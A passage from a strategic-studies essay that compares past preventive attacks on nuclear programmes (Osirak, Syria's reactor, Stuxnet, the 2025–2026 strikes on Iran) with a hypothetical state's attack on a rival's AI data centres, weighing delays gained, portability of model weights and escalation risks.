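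After the raid on Osirak, Saddam Hussein brought back his leading nuclear physicist, who had been under arrest, and told him to build a bomb in secret. The programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty so that inspectors could confirm that Osirak was destroyed while the weapons work continued elsewhere, and the KGB taught the Iraqis how to disguise and disperse their buildings. In the 1991 Gulf War, American bombers missed some sites because the United States did not know they existed.

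Jeremy Tamsett has made the best case for the raid. He argues that it forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriching uranium, which proved so difficult that Iraq still had no bomb in 1991. Reiter answers that Iraq had not solved the problems of designing a weapon either, so it would have had no bomb by then even without the raid. Both arguments depend on guessing what Iraq would have done without the raid. It is much clearer that the raid left outsiders knowing less about Iraq's programme.

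Israel's other peacetime raid, on a Syrian reactor in 2007, gives more support to the case for striking first. Syria bulldozed the ruins, few governments complained, and there is no sign that Syria rebuilt the plant. Syria had relied on North Korean help and a single site.

### Stuxnet

The Stuxnet worm is the main precedent for sabotage by software. The United States and Israel almost certainly created it, though neither has admitted doing so. Around the beginning of 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at its Natanz plant, and most analysts blame the worm for at least some of the damage.

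American officials told the journalist David Sanger that the operation had set Iran's nuclear programme back by 18 months to two years. Ivanka Barzashka examined the inspectors' figures in a 2013 article and found little lasting harm. Iran kept installing centrifuges and was soon producing more enriched uranium than before. The officials had a reason to exaggerate their success, and the production figures are public, so the lower estimate deserves more weight.

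Stuxnet did stay limited. Iran's engineers seem to have spent months looking for ordinary faults, and Iran did not go to war when it learned of the sabotage, although American officials blamed it for later cyberattacks on banks. But once security companies had published their analyses of the worm, its makers could hardly use it again. The United States and Israel, which had secretly used it to sabotage Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, bombed the plant 15 years later.

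### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States soon joined. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except one, whose condition nobody outside Iran knows. An early American assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at a few months, while the Pentagon soon claimed one to two years. On 28 February 2026 the two countries attacked again. According to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), they killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and hit command posts, air defences, missile sites and airfields.

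The second war seems to have gained almost no further time. Reuters' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (2026) put the time Iran would need to build a weapon at up to a year, the same as after the 2025 attack. On this estimate, the attacks delayed Iran by less than a year, because it would already have needed some time to build a weapon before them.

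Most of what Iran needs for a bomb probably survived. Before the attacks it had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for up to ten bombs if enriched further. Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026) cites an assessment that 265 to 287 kilograms may lie buried at Isfahan, with the rest at two other sites. Most of the uranium is in cylinders about the size of a scuba tank, which Iran could move without heavy equipment if it can reach them.

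International inspectors should check such material every month, but they have not seen it since the first attack. On 12 June 2025 Iran told them about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which they were due to visit the next day, when the bombing began. In November 2026 inspectors still did not know exactly where the plant was. Iran refuses to discuss inspections while the American president is threatening to attack, and the United States has offered up to $20 million for information about the programme. Stephen N R reports in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb* that Iran has raised the prospect of enriching uranium to 90 per cent, the level used in weapons.

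The attacks have not made Iran easier to bargain with either. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026) reported that in July American analysts thought the two countries were stuck between peace and war. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, judged that the efforts to destroy Iran's nuclear facilities and coerce its government had not succeeded so far. Iran still has no known bomb, as advocates of the attacks can point out, but it had none before them, and nobody can say whether it would have built one by now without them.

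| Attack | Estimates of the delay | What the target did next |
|---|---|---|
| Osirak, 1981 | From almost none to 15 years | Started a much larger programme in secret |
| Syria, 2007 | No known rebuilding | Cleared away the ruins |
| Natanz, by Stuxnet | From little or none to two years | Kept adding centrifuges |
| Iran, June 2025 | From a few months to two years | Kept its uranium and shut inspectors out of the bombed sites |
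| Iran, from February 2026 | No measurable addition | Struck back, and kept inspectors out |

In 2012 Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the news suggested, because Israel and Iran had never fought a war directly and Iran had spread its programme over too many sites for bombing to work well. By 2025 the first reason no longer applied, since the two countries had fired missiles at each other in 2024. The second still applied, but it did not prevent an attack on Iran that year. A's leaders might likewise strike B's data centres even if their own experts expected a disappointing result.

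### From centrifuges to data centres

None of the programmes in the table belonged to a nuclear power. The United States and China, which lead in AI, could both answer an attack with nuclear weapons, though they might not. In May 2025 India bombed targets deep inside Pakistan, and the next month Ukrainian drones destroyed or damaged some of Russia's long-range bombers. Neither Pakistan nor Russia responded with nuclear weapons. But the fighting between India and Pakistan lasted only days, and Russia kept its missiles and submarines. B might react differently if it thought A was trying to keep it weak permanently.

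A large data centre is in some ways an easier target than Iran's tunnels, because it is hard to hide and its owner cannot quickly replace tens of thousands of advanced chips. But the attacks that worked best were on programmes with one vital site, whereas Mazarr thinks an attacker would have to hit hundreds of sites to stop an AI programme.

Israel destroyed Osirak before the reactor was finished, so no plutonium was left behind, but if A destroyed a data centre after B had finished training a model, B could still have copies elsewhere. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. B would need only enough chips to run it. Iran's enriched uranium poses a similar problem because it is compact enough to move away from the centrifuges that produced it. A would therefore gain most by attacking before B finished training,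 but that is also when A would know least about what the model could do.

A delay of a few months might be worth more in AI than in a nuclear programme, if A used the time to protect its own forces. A would also be attacking a project rather than an arsenal, so even partial success would be useful, whereas a disarming strike that missed one submarine could be a catastrophe. But B would keep every nuclear weapon it had before the attack and would have a much stronger motive to use its AI against A. B probably could not expand its AI industry as much as Iraq expanded its nuclear programme, but it could move chips from commercial work to the armed forces and hide how it was using them. If B had been letting A count those chips, it would presumably stop.

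Most attacks on nuclear sites came during wars that had started for other reasons, which suggests that a strike on a rival's AI is also most likely during such a war. Rendall and colleagues point out that a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, and that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. Leaders who would never have bombed a data centre in peacetime might add one to their targets during that war.

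### What rarity can prove

Burdette and Demelash judge that preventive war over AI is unlikely, which fits the history of leaders passing up opportunities to strike first at a nuclear rival. American leaders did not attack the Soviet Union when only the United States had the bomb, and they let China test one. In September 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, a White House aide outlined a small surprise attack on the Soviet Union's few long-range nuclear weapons, but President Kennedy did not order it.

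These leaders faced less danger in waiting than A does. The United States was about to lose its monopoly, but it would have kept its own bombs, whereas A fears losing its ability to retaliate. No past state has been certain of losing that ability, but A would hardly ever be certain of it either. A fairer comparison is with states that had good reason to fear for their deterrents, of which there are perhaps three: the Soviet Union in 1961, China in 1969, and the Soviet Union again in the early 1980s, when the KGB's computer showed it falling behind. None of them attacked, but even if such states struck first half the time, there would be a one in eight chance that all three held back.

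The Soviet Union's response in 1961 and 1962 is still a warning for A. American satellites had shown how few long-range missiles the Soviet Union had, and in October 1961 the Pentagon announced how far ahead the United States was. Khrushchev did not attack, but the following year he sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, partly to protect an ally and partly, most historians think, to close the gap quickly. Kennedy's advisers considered bombing the sites and invading the island, not knowing that Soviet troops there already had dozens of battlefield nuclear weapons.
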